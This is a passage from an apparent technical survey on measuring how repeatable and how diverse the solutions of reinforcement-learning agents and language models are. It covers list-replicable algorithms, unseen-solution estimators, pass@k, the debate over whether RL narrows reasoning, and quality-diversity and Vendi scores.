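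Two seeds of a third method, Diffusion Policy, differed in how often they recovered from a missed grasp. Both almost always missed the ball with their first grasp, but one then reached it in 7 of 10 episodes and the other in 2 of 20. If the episodes were independent, a gap this large in that direction would arise by chance about once in 600 times. But Diffusion Policy was also the least consistent method when the researchers retested the same checkpoint, so the evidence for a difference between the seeds is weaker than this figure suggests.

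A single seed per condition can also lead to the wrong conclusion about a reward. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with a reward for accuracy and three times with a reward for faithfulness. The dependence gap, a behavioural measure, was 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110 with the accuracy reward, and 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063 with the faithfulness reward. Every result was statistically significant within its training run. A researcher who trained one model per reward could have found a larger gap with either reward, depending on the seeds.

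In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) define training repeatability directly from policies. They measure how much the action probabilities of two agents from independent training runs differ in each state, then average over states and pairs of agents, weighting each state by how often the algorithm's agents visit it. A low value means consistent behaviour.

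Suppose three lever-box agents always press A B D, B C D and C A D respectively, and W measures their disagreement. Any two of them disagree completely in the starting state, which makes up a third of the states they visit. If each would also continue correctly after the others' first presses, they agree in every other state and the disagreement is 1/3. If their responses in those unfamiliar states are arbitrary, the disagreement could be anything up to 1, even though their recorded runs are the same in both cases.

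Hussing and colleagues point out that an algorithm could get a perfect consistency score by always producing the same useless policy, so the score needs to be used alongside another measure, such as return. They also warn that consistency may be measured in different states for different algorithms.

Their method for improving consistency, QED, makes agents act more randomly where their value estimates are uncertain. It starts from a policy of the form

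π(a | s) proportional to exp(Q(s, a) / α)

where Q is the estimated value of an action and α is the temperature. Suppose one agent values two actions at 1.0 and 0.9, and another values them at 0.9 and 1.0. At a temperature of 0.01, each takes its favourite almost every time and they act in opposite ways. At a temperature of 1, each takes its favourite about 52.5% of the time, so their policies are nearly identical. Ideally the temperature would depend on how much different training runs disagree about values, but a single training run has no access to the others. QED therefore trains two value networks side by side and uses the disagreement between them as a substitute.

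Across 18 control tasks, QED reduced the divergence between training runs by up to two orders of magnitude and the variance of returns by about half, though agents learned somewhat more slowly. The drop in divergence should be interpreted with some caution, because randomness alone brings policies closer together on this measure. If the two agents in the example took only their most probable actions once deployed, they would differ as much as before.

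### Algorithms that return one of k policies

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning*, ask how many different policies an algorithm might produce. An algorithm is weakly (k, δ)-list replicable if every task has a list of at most k policies that contains the algorithm's final policy with probability at least 1 − δ. The list may depend on the task but not on the seed or the data. An algorithm that always produced one of the three lever-box agents would have k = 3. Perfect repeatability would mean k = 1, which no algorithm can guarantee even for some simple problems.

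The strong form also requires the sequence of policies that the agent tries during training, together with the final policy, to come from a list of at most k sequences. This could matter in a clinical trial, where each policy the algorithm tries affects patients.

Separate training runs of an ordinary algorithm can produce very many different policies when actions are nearly tied. Suppose a task has H stages, each with two actions that are almost equally good. The algorithm estimates their values from limited data, so a small error decides which looks better. If the choice at each stage is independent, there are 2ᴴ possible policies, or 256 for eight stages.

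Zhang and colleagues replace the usual choice of the highest-valued action with a different rule:

1. Estimate the value of every action.
2. Go through the actions in a fixed order.
3. Take the first whose estimated value is within a tolerance r of the highest.

Suppose two actions have true values of 0.500 and 0.501, and each estimate can be wrong by up to 0.005. The usual rule picks the first action in some training runs and the second in others. With a tolerance of 0.02, the new rule always picks the first.

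The rule is still unstable if an action is worse than the best by almost exactly the tolerance, because an estimation error can put it on either side of the cut-off. The theoretical version therefore draws the tolerance at random from a range, so the tolerance is unlikely to fall close to any of the true gaps in value. The policy can change only when the tolerance crosses one of these gaps. With S states, A actions and H steps, there are at most S × A × H gaps, so the algorithm has at most S × A × H + 1 likely policies, provided it can sample any state and action from a simulator.

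An agent that has to reach states by acting needs a longer list. The proven bounds on its length grow as S²AH² for the weak form and S³AH³ for the strong form, which are large but not exponential. These guarantees apply to tasks small enough for the algorithm to enumerate every state, not to neural networks.

### The grid-world experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on a 5-by-5 grid. The agent starts in one corner and must reach the opposite corner by moving right or up. Each move succeeds about half the time, and a failed move ends the attempt. One direction is slightly more likely to succeed in each cell, and the favoured direction alternates between neighbouring cells. The algorithm ran 500 times for each tolerance, each time estimating these chances from fresh samples and planning a policy.

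| Tolerance | Distinct policies in 500 training runs |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary planner) | 465 |
| 0.001 | 442 |
| 0.002 | 415 |
| 0.0035 | 362 |
| 0.005 | 290 |
| 0.01 | 160 |
| 0.02 | 56 |

The ordinary planner produced a new policy almost every time, so more training runs would probably have raised its count. Zhang and colleagues also counted trajectories, the sequences of moves the policies would make from start to goal.

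| Measure | Ordinary planner | Tolerance of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct policies | 465 | 56 |
| Distinct trajectories | 64 | 5 |
| Trajectories needed to cover 90% of training runs | 40 | 2 |
| Share of training runs with the most common trajectory | 9.2% | 89.0% |

Policies outnumber trajectories because a policy specifies a move for every cell, while any route passes through only eight cells before the goal. Two policies that differ only in a cell off their shared route produce the same trajectory. Both moves lead towards the goal in 16 cells, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, sensible policies. There are only 70 routes, and the ordinary planner found 64 of these routes.

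Zhang and colleagues call the trajectory count a "strong list", but it does not test the strong form as they define it. The strong form concerns the policies an agent tries while learning, and they counted only the moves of the final policy.

The number of trajectories is more relevant than the number of policies to someone watching the agent work. Policies that follow the same trajectory look different only if something takes the agent off its usual route. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, studied policies that visit the same states and choose the same actions but rely on different features of their input. Ensembles of these policies coped better with changed conditions than individual policies did. This suggests that policies that behave identically in testing may behave differently elsewhere.

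### What the tolerance costs

Zhang and colleagues prove that the rule loses at most r × H in expected return, plus a term for estimation error. They do not report returns for the grid, and the guarantee is no use there. The goal is eight moves away and each move succeeds about half the time, so a policy reaches it in about 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, of attempts. With a reward of 1 at the goal, the expected return is about 0.004, which is far less than the loss of 0.02 × 8, or 0.16, that the bound allows.

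A tolerance of 0.02 is about five times the value of the whole task at the start, so in the first few cells even an action with no chance of success would be within it. The planner still reached the goal because its fixed order puts "right" first, and moving right from those cells always leads towards the goal.

The actual loss can be estimated by assuming that the favoured direction succeeds 52% of the time and the other 48%, as in a simpler experiment in the same paper. The best route alternates between right and up and succeeds with probability 0.52⁸, or 0.53%. The new planner probably goes right four times and then up four times, which takes four favoured moves and four unfavoured ones and succeeds 0.39% of the time. The agent would lose about 27% of its expected return in exchange for repeatability.

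In the simpler experiment, which has eight stages with two actions each, a tolerance of 0.03 reduced the number of policies from 168 to 12. This experiment cannot show whether the tolerance reduces reward, because the better action at every stage also comes first in the fixed order.

Zhang and colleagues also used the rule with learning algorithms in three standard control tasks. Larger tolerances made performance more stable but lowered it. In the Atari game NameThisGame, however, shrinking the tolerance during training raised the score by over 10%. The results are means and spreads of scores, which do not show whether the agents also behaved more alike.

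## Counting distinct solutions

Repeatability describes how alike an agent's runs are, while a count of distinct solutions describes how many different ways the agent succeeds. Before counting, the analyst has to decide when two successful sequences are the same solution.

### When two successes are the same solution

Agent 2 succeeded in the lever box eight times, using four different sequences. Collapsing immediate repeats leaves three solutions: A B D, B C D and C A D.

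A canonical form is an action sequence with irrelevant differences removed, so that equivalent solutions look identical. The analyst's choice of what to remove can greatly change the count. Collapsing immediate repeats reduces the box's 23,607 successful sequences to 2,535. Many of these differ only in the failed attempts before the last reset, and removing those attempts as well leaves three sequences.

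| Rule for "same solution" | Agent 2's solutions | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sequence | 4 | Counts trivial differences as new solutions |
| Canonical form | 3 | Merges sequences if a removed difference mattered |
| Final result | 1 | Merges every route to the same end |
| Mechanism used | 1 or 3 | Depends on how broadly the analyst defines a mechanism |
| Model as judge | Depends on the judge | Groups similar cases inconsistently |

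Collapsing repeats is safe in the lever box but would merge different routes through a maze.

Comparing final results works only if successful attempts can end differently. Every success in the lever box ends with an open door, and all correct answers to a mathematics question are the same. The method suits problems like the one in *Estimating the Number of Stable Configurations for the Generalized Thomson Problem* (2015), where each trial of an optimisation program ends in a stable configuration and the aim is to count the different ones.

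*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares solutions by mechanism, counting the "reasoning routes" that language models take when answering questions in mathematics, science and coding. Two answers take different routes if they represent the problem differently or rely on a different main idea, such as simplifying an expression instead of searching through every case. Differences in notation do not count. Choosing the level of detail is difficult. For example, Agent 2's three solutions could count as three mechanisms, or as one mechanism (press a working pair, then the door) with three settings.

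People take a long time to read thousands of answers, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. Cheng and colleagues had one model describe the approach in each answer. It then grouped the descriptions for each question, without labels showing which system wrote an answer or whether it was correct, and a second model checked the groups. *DyJR* (2026), which presents a training method meant to preserve diversity, gave its judge all 16 answers from one system at a time, with labels for correctness. Such a judge could divide one system's answers more finely than another's. The paper warns that the groups can be sensitive to the judge's decisions.

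A similarity threshold alone does not produce groups that can be counted. Suppose two sequences count as the same if they are one edit apart. A B D then matches A B B D, and A B B D matches A B B B D, but A B D does not match A B B B D. The analyst would need another rule to group such chains.

### Comparing equal numbers of successes

Even with a fixed rule, the count depends on how many successes the analyst examines. Suppose that Agent 2's solutions have true probabilities of 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8. The chance that n successes all miss a solution with probability p is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

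expected number of distinct solutions = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

| Successes examined | Expected distinct solutions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.53 |
| 4 | 2.08 |
| 8 | 2.56 |
| 20 | 2.93 |

An agent that succeeds more often will therefore tend to show more solutions, even if it is no more varied. Ecologists have the same problem when they compare the number of species in a large sample and a small one. Their remedy is rarefaction, which calculates how many species a smaller sample would have contained on average. If an agent has N successes, of which nᵢ use solution i, then a random subset of m successes contains on average

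Σ [1 − C(N − nᵢ, m) / C(N, m)]

distinct solutions, where C(N, m) again counts the ways to choose m from N. Suppose another agent opens the door in only four runs, twice with A B D and twice with B C D. It has two solutions and Agent 2 has three. But four successes by Agent 2 would contain 2.29 solutions on average, so most of the gap comes from Agent 2's higher success rate.

Cheng and colleagues make this adjustment, using as many answers from each model as the model with fewer identifiable approaches can supply.

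Other studies compare equal numbers of attempts instead. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) defines strategy coverage as the share of a problem's known successful strategies that a model finds within k attempts. The known strategies come from pooling the correct answers of all the systems compared. After 32 attempts, coverage was 62.2% for a model trained with the paper's method, EAPO, and 51.6% for one trained with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. The EAPO model was also correct more often, averaging 31.0% across six benchmarks, compared with 24.5% for the GRPO model. Coverage measures how many strategies a user would get from 32 attempts, but not whether the successes are more varied.

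### Estimating solutions not yet seen

Rarefaction calculates what a smaller sample would have shown, but estimating what a larger one would show is harder. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains that species seen only a few times provide information about those not seen at all, and describes how the statisticians Efron and Thisted applied this idea to Shakespeare's vocabulary by treating words as species.

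The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next success will use a new solution:

unseen probability ≈ f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of solutions seen exactly once and n is the number of successes. To see why this works, take each success in turn and check whether its solution appears among the others. For Agent 2, only the single C A D fails this check, so the estimate is 1/8.

Chao1, which comes from work that Anne Chao published in 1984, estimates the total number of solutions:

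total ≈ S + f₁² / (2f₂)

where S is the number of solutions seen so far and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. Agent 2 has S = 3, f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 1, which gives 3.5. The formula fails if f₂ is zero. A common correction replaces the added term with f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)), which gives 3 for Agent 2.

If failed attempts before a reset do not count, the box has only three solutions, so the true unseen probability is 0. The estimates of 1/8 for that probability and 3.5 for the number of solutions are therefore both too high. One more run of C A D would have lowered them to 0 and 3. *Two Questions about Data-Oriented Parsing*, a paper on language processing, notes that Good–Turing gives good estimates when many types share the same frequency, but few agents have that many solutions.

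Both methods assume that each success is an independent draw from fixed probabilities. This is false if the agent is still learning or remembers its earlier attempts. Chao1 also tends to be too low if some solutions are much rarer than others, so statisticians usually treat it as a lower bound.

The estimates apply to the solutions an agent uses, which may be fewer than the task allows. Agent 1 has an estimated unseen probability of 0 and a Chao1 total of 1, although the box has two other solutions. The zero is uncertain even for Agent 1's own behavior. If Agent 1 used a second solution in 30% of its successes, there would still be about a 6% chance of not seeing that solution in eight successes.

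Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied this approach to what language models know. In one experiment, they asked 30,000 times for 20 theorems, checked the names against reference sources and merged different names for the same theorem. They then used a smoothed version of Good–Turing, because the plain estimate of how many new items will appear is extremely variable. ChatGPT-4o named fewer theorems than ChatGPT-3.5 (702 versus 868) but had a higher estimated total (1,189 versus 1,064).

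The published estimates show that even the smoothed method can be unstable. For Mistral-7B, they imply 1,234 unseen anatomical diseases but only 417 unseen human diseases of all kinds, although the first group is part of the second. One reason may be that the 50 diseases in an answer are not independent draws, because a model writing a list normally avoids repeating itself. The estimates also extrapolate to 100 times as many queries as the researchers made.

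Less ambitious estimates can work well if there is enough data. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) found that 20% of *Hamlet* was enough to estimate accurately the number of different words in the play. However, that sample is about 6,400 words, far more than the number of successes in most agent evaluations.

### The effective number of solutions

A plain count gives a solution that an agent uses once the same weight as one it uses all the time. The effective number of solutions is the number of equally common solutions that would give the observed diversity. There are two usual versions, where pᵢ is the share of successes that use solution i:

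- Shannon version: e raised to the power H, where H is the entropy of the shares, with natural logarithms.
- Inverse sum of squares: 1 / Σ pᵢ².

Agent 2's entropy is 0.90, so its effective number is 2.46 by the first formula. The squares of its shares add up to 25/64 + 4/64 + 1/64, or 0.47, so the second formula gives 2.13. This is lower because squaring reduces the influence of rare solutions. Both formulas give 1 for Agent 1, and both would give 3 for an agent that used all three solutions equally often.

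The sum of squares Σ pᵢ² is also the probability that two independent successes use the same solution, since the chance that both use solution i is pᵢ². The effective number of solutions is the reciprocal of this match probability, so repeatability falls whenever diversity rises. For example, a match probability of 0.47 gives an effective number of 2.13. If an agent is reported to have both high repeatability and high diversity, the two measures must use different rules or different sets of runs.

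Comparing Agent 2's 28 pairs of successes gave a lower match rate, 0.39. Calculating the rate from the shares is equivalent to drawing runs with replacement, so a run can be paired with itself, which always produces a match. The pairwise rate avoids this bias, which is largest in small samples. Its inverse gives an effective number of 2.55.

*Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* applies the pairwise formula to final answers, including wrong ones, on problems that the untrained model usually failed. The match rate was 0.166 after GRPO and 0.101 after EAPO, equivalent to about 6 and 10 equally common answers. Since each problem has only one correct answer, nearly all of this diversity is among mistakes, which are not additional solutions. The paper suggests that varied mistakes give a model more chances of finding the correct answer.

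### Blocking solutions already used

An agent that knows several solutions but strongly prefers one will show little variety in ordinary runs. In *Beyond One Path*, Park, Baek and colleagues (2026) blocked each solution after its first use to test whether agents could find alternatives.

Park and colleagues' benchmark, MUTATE, has ten text-based scenarios similar to escape rooms. An agent moves between places, collects tools, combines them and uses them on objects. In one scenario, it has to deal with a beehive. It can put on protective clothing and remove the nest, calm the bees with smoke, call experts using a number from a flyer, or lure the bees to a tree. The researchers wrote these paths in advance and made each one depend on a different mechanism.

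Each agent has four attempts at a scenario. After a success, the instructions for later attempts forbid the action that completed the scenario. Six scenarios have one phase and four have two. Each phase has four paths, for a total of 56. The real maximum may be 55, because the catalogue lists one path as absent from a scenario about a stranded van.

Park and colleagues tested eight models. The table shows results for the stronger model from each of four families, first as an ordinary agent and then with ReDNA, the researchers' method for encouraging alternatives.

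| Solver | Paths found, ordinary agent | Paths found with ReDNA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 (53.6%) | 41 (73.2%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 27 (48.2%) | 38 (67.9%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 (39.3%) | 36 (64.3%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13 (23.2%) | 29 (51.8%) |
| Human average | 44.75 (79.9%) | Not applicable |

The other four models found between 7 and 25 paths. A common failure was to change tools but keep the same mechanism. For example, after the instructions ruled out loosening a rusty gate with detergent, Claude considered putting detergent on a metal pipe to make it slippery.

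ReDNA starts when an agent has failed repeatedly with one object. It prompts the model to suggest what it could do with the available tools, without mentioning the goal or the failures. A second prompt includes both and has the model choose among its ideas. The table's figures come from a single set of attempts without deliberate randomness. When Park and colleagues repeated the test three times with some randomness, Claude averaged 61.3% with ReDNA instead of 73.2%, still higher than the ordinary agent's 50.0%.

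The human average comes from only four graduate students, recruited from the researchers' own laboratory and neighbouring groups, and the models are no longer among the strongest available. The gap is therefore weak evidence of how people and AI compare in general.

The count also depends heavily on the agent's ability. In a scenario with one phase, each success adds one path, so an agent that fails once in four attempts cannot find all four paths. An agent could score badly because it has no alternative solutions or because it has them but carries them out poorly.

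Blocking also changes the measure from the number of solutions an agent uses by choice, which is what the effective number measures, to the number it can find when it has to. Agent 1 might do well in such a test even though it always presses A B D when it succeeds. The statistics for unseen solutions no longer apply either, because every solution appears exactly once under blocking and the Good–Turing estimate would always be 1.

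### Why pass@k does not count solutions

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, often appears in discussions of diversity. If an agent succeeds in c of n recorded attempts at a task, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Pass@k is one minus the share of groups of k attempts in which every attempt failed. Both lever-box agents succeeded in eight of ten runs, so both have a pass@2 of 1 − 1/45, or about 0.98. Because the formula counts only successes, the agents get the same score even though one has a single solution and the other has three.

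Pass@k averaged over a benchmark measures how many problems a model can solve. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems, while another has a 90% chance on six of them and no chance on the other four. The second has the higher pass@1, at 54% compared with 10%. With 64 attempts, the first reaches 99.9% and the second only 60%. These scores would be the same whether the models used one method per problem or twenty.

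In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) use pass@k as evidence about the variety of solution paths. They fine-tuned one model on examples from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday digital tasks, and another on a broader set of computer tasks. In a version of AppWorld that contained planted solutions, the first model had the higher pass@1 (44.2% vs. 34.5%) but the lower pass@10 (65.8% vs. 69.0%). The ranking also reversed between pass@1 and pass@10 on the original benchmark. They conclude that narrow training reduces the variety of paths an agent explores. This is plausible, but the scores show only that the first model's successes were concentrated on fewer tasks.

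### Whether reinforcement learning narrows solutions

Reinforcement learning makes successful behaviour more common, so a model's best approach to a problem could replace its other approaches. The debate about whether this happens in language models began with pass@k, and participants often confuse the number of problems a model can solve with the number of ways it solves each one.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes models find correct answers more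 efficiently but narrows the range of problems they can solve.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. It counts an attempt as successful only if the reasoning is also correct, and reports that trained models then have the advantage at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had checked by hand for lucky guesses on the hardest problems each model solved. On the GSM8K benchmark, the base model produced at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 of these problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. Guessing therefore does not explain the results there, but the check covered few problems. Lucky guesses are much less likely in coding, where a program has to pass a set of tests.

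A smaller experiment supports the view that training mostly brings out existing abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a model failed before training and solved afterwards. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved all 29. This is not very surprising, because the base model had failed each problem only once, with its most probable answer, and solved 23.5% of them with a single random attempt. The paper also reports that much longer training produced modest improvements in reasoning.

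Cheng and colleagues repeated the pass@k comparison with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The table gives results on four benchmarks for one model, Qwen3-14B, before and after training on mathematics.

| Benchmark | Pass@1, before → after | Pass@1024, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics competition) | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
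| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.7% → 46.0% | 100% → 97.5% |
| BoxNet (puzzles) | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |

The number of solvable problems fell on two benchmarks and rose on the other two. Each AIME competition has only 30 problems, so those changes amount to two problems in each direction. GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice, so 1,024 random guesses per question would almost certainly get every question right at least once. BoxNet has the largest change in pass@1024, and Cheng and colleagues find that coverage generally grows where the base model rarely succeeds.

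They also counted the routes directly, using 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions. The average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.38 to 0.78 for the decrease. It fell on all six benchmarks in this part of the study, including AIME 2025, where the number of solvable problems rose, so a model can solve more problems while using fewer approaches to each.

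Of the base model's 16 answers to one coding question, eight used binary search (repeatedly halving a sorted list), six compared every pair of items and two used a third method. All 16 of the trained model's answers used binary search. The effective number of methods, which is one divided by the sum of the squares of each method's share of the answers, fell from 2.46 to 1.

Training also changed which routes appeared. On another question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared pairs directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search. Across all questions, 12.7% of the trained model's answers took a route that was absent from the base model's answers to the same question. Some of these routes may not be new, because a route that the base model takes 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being absent from 16 answers. Comparing a second set of 16 base answers with the first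 would show how many absences to expect by chance.

*DyJR* found a larger decrease with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. On 50 mathematics problems, the judge identified 2.6 strategies per problem in the base model, 1.3 after GRPO and 2.2 after the paper's own method, so the narrowing depends partly on the training method. As in Cheng and colleagues' study, the counts include strategies that led to wrong answers, so part of the decrease may come from models abandoning approaches that do not work.

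*Select and Improve* (2026) taught one model to reason forwards, another backwards and a third to do either at random, then trained all three by reinforcement learning on longer problems. The forward and backward models stopped improving at about 60% and 50% accuracy. The third did better because it could learn which approach suited each type of problem. It would then use fewer approaches on any one problem, but would still need both across the whole set.

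*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) says researchers still debate whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities. There is stronger evidence that it reduces the number of approaches per problem than that it reduces the number of problems a model can solve. But both studies that counted approaches used Qwen3 models and relied on a language model as the judge.

### Why poor solutions need a threshold

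An incompetent agent can appear very diverse. An agent that pressed buttons at random would open the lever box in about 20% of runs. If each exact sequence counted as a separate solution, the effective number of solutions in its successful runs would be about 44, compared with 3.6 for Agent 2. Most of this variety comes from wasted presses and failed attempts before the door opens.

A better equivalence rule reduces the problem but does not remove it. If only the final working pair counts, the random agent uses the three solutions equally often, so its effective number is 3, still higher than Agent 2's 2.13. Over eight successes each, the random agent would also average more distinct solutions than Agent 2, 2.88 compared with 2.56.

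One remedy is to count only successes that meet a quality threshold, and to compare agents over equal numbers of runs rather than equal numbers of successes. The table shows the expected number of distinct solutions in ten runs, assuming Agent 2's observed frequencies are its true probabilities.

| Successes that count | Random agent | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.49 | 2.54 |
| Those with at most four actions | 0.73 | 2.54 |

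The threshold does not affect Agent 2, because none of its successes takes more than four actions, but it halves the random agent's count.

Length is only one possible criterion. In one MUTATE scenario, an agent can stop a washing machine by entering a code or by damaging its drain hose with a fire axe. Each counts as one path, though the machine's owner would probably accept only the code. In the coding question where Cheng and colleagues saw three routes become one, the trained model no longer compared every pair, a method that becomes very slow on long lists. A speed threshold might have excluded those answers from the base model's count, making the apparent loss of diversity smaller.

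Evaluators choose the threshold by judgement, and a strict threshold can exclude an unusual solution that would improve with practice. They can report the count at several thresholds to show how much it depends on that choice.

Quality also matters when developers use varied solutions as training data. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) tested whether seeing several approaches to a problem helps a model even when those approaches lead to wrong answers. The researchers trained models on between 2 and 16 such approaches and then applied reinforcement learning. These models did worse on all six benchmarks than a model that received only the reinforcement learning, and adding more approaches did not help.

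## Measuring diversity when solutions differ by degree

A robot arm that picks up a cup 100 times makes 100 different movements, because its commands almost never match exactly. A count of distinct sequences would therefore be 100 both for an arm that always reaches from the left and for one that varies its grasp. The Good–Turing estimate also can't distinguish them, because it is always 100% when every sequence appears only once. Long texts have the same problem, because a language model almost never writes the same page of reasoning twice.

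To measure how much solutions differ, some researchers divide a space of behaviours into cells and record which cells the solutions reach. Others compare every pair of solutions and summarise the similarities.

### Behaviour descriptors

An analyst places a solution in a space of behaviours by reducing it to a few numbers, called its behaviour descriptor. *Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization through Diverse Quality Species* (2023) gives two examples: the agent's final position and the share of time that a robot's feet touch the ground. For language-model agents, *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) uses four descriptors, for the mix of actions, the locations visited, the changes of direction and the area covered.

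A descriptor keeps some features of a behaviour and discards the rest. If it keeps only the final position, two robots that reach the same spot in the kitchen through different doors have the same descriptor.

### The quality-diversity score

Quality-diversity algorithms search for a large collection of solutions that are both good and varied. Feiden and Garcke (2025), in *Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Through the Occupancy Measure*, describe a prominent one, MAP-Elites. It divides the descriptor space into cells, starts with some random policies and then repeats three steps:

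1. Copy a stored policy and change it.
2. Run the new policy to find its quality and its descriptor.
3. Store the new policy if its cell is empty or if it is better than the policy already there.

Coverage is the share of cells that contain a policy. The quality-diversity (QD) score is the sum of the qualities of the best policy in each occupied cell.

Suppose two algorithms each produce four policies for a walking robot. The table gives each policy's quality and two possible descriptors, all on a scale from 0 to 1.

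| Algorithm | Quality | Share of time the left foot is on the ground | Body height |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| X | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| X | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| X | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Y | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Y | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Y | 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

The QD scores depend on the descriptor and on the number of equal cells.

| Descriptor | Cells | QD score of X | QD score of Y |
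|---|---|---|---|
| Foot contact | 2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Foot contact | 4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Foot contact | 10 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Body height | 4 | 0.7 | 3.3 |

With four cells for foot contact, Y's policies at 0.12 and 0.22 share a cell, as do those at 0.62 and 0.72, so only the better policy in each pair counts. With ten cells, every policy has its own cell and Y scores higher on quality. If the descriptor is body height instead, only one of X's policies counts, because they all hold the body at about the same height.

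Cell boundaries can also separate similar policies and group dissimilar ones. With two cells split at 0.5, policies at 0.49 and 0.51 count as different, while policies at 0.01 and 0.49 count as the same.

Very small cells do not solve the problem. A grid that divides a contact measurement for each of a four-legged robot's feet into ten intervals has 10,000 cells. With ten such measurements, it would have ten billion. Nearly every policy would then have its own cell, so coverage would again just count policies. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) calls this exponential growth a fundamental limitation of fixed grids.

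*Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) scores solutions without dividing the descriptor space into cells. Each solution lights up the space around it, more brightly if its quality is higher, and the score is the total light over the space. This removes the arbitrary boundaries between cells, but the researcher still has to choose how far the light spreads. As the spread shrinks, the score approaches the ordinary QD score on a very fine grid.

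A policy with a return of −50 would lower the QD score if it filled an empty cell. Feiden and Garcke explain that researchers therefore add a constant to each return, so that every occupied cell raises the score. If the constant is too large, the score depends almost entirely on how many cells are occupied, as it would if 1,000 were added to qualities between 0 and 1.

The score also combines the number of policies with their quality. Ten policies of quality 0.3 and four of quality 0.75 both add up to 3, so coverage should appear alongside the score. Neither figure is comparable between studies that use different cells. When comparing several descriptors, Feiden and Garcke therefore used neither and looked only at the best policy each search found.

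### The Vendi score

The Vendi score needs no cells. Friedman and Dieng introduced it in *The Vendi Score* (2022) as an effective number of unique items that takes partial similarity into account. The calculation has four steps:

1. Give every pair of solutions a similarity, where 1 means identical and 0 means completely different.
2. Arrange the similarities in an n-by-n matrix K, where n is the number of solutions, and divide every entry by n.
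3. Find the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of the result.
4. Take the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a particular vector. Here the eigenvalues add up to 1 and, for a suitable similarity function, none is negative, so we can use them in the formula as we would the shares of different solutions.

For two solutions with similarity s, the matrix K/2 has ½ on the diagonal and s/2 elsewhere. Multiplying the vector (1, 1) by this matrix scales it by (1 + s)/2, and multiplying (1, −1) scales it by (1 − s)/2, so these two factors are the eigenvalues.

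| Similarity s | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1.00 |

If similarity can only be 0 or 1, the eigenvalues above zero are the shares of each solution, and the Vendi score equals the Shannon version of the effective number of solutions. Agent 2's eight successes in the lever box then score 2.46, as before. But any two of its three solutions have an edit similarity of one-third, and using that value instead of 0 lowers the score to 2.26.

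*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2023) extends the Vendi Score to a family of scores that differ in how much influence they give rare items. When any two solutions are either identical or completely different, one member of this family is the inverse sum of squares, which gave 2.13 for Agent 2.

Some researchers use the determinant of K, which is the product of its eigenvalues. For two solutions, it is 1 − s². *Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (2026), which measures the diversity of robot demonstrations, notes that the determinant falls to 0 as any two demonstrations become identical. For example, two identical solutions and one completely different one have a determinant of 0 but a Vendi score of 1.89.

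*VendiRL* (Lintunen, 2025) applies the Vendi score to agents that learn a set of skills without any task reward. Eight untrained skills moved around overlapping areas and scored 2.646. Eight skills trained with an established method kept to separate areas and scored 7.617, close to the maximum of eight.

### Comparing sets of equal size

A larger set tends to have a higher Vendi score even if its solutions are no more different from each other. If every pair has a similarity of 0.5, the score is 1.75 for two solutions, 5.35 for ten and 8.09 for twenty.

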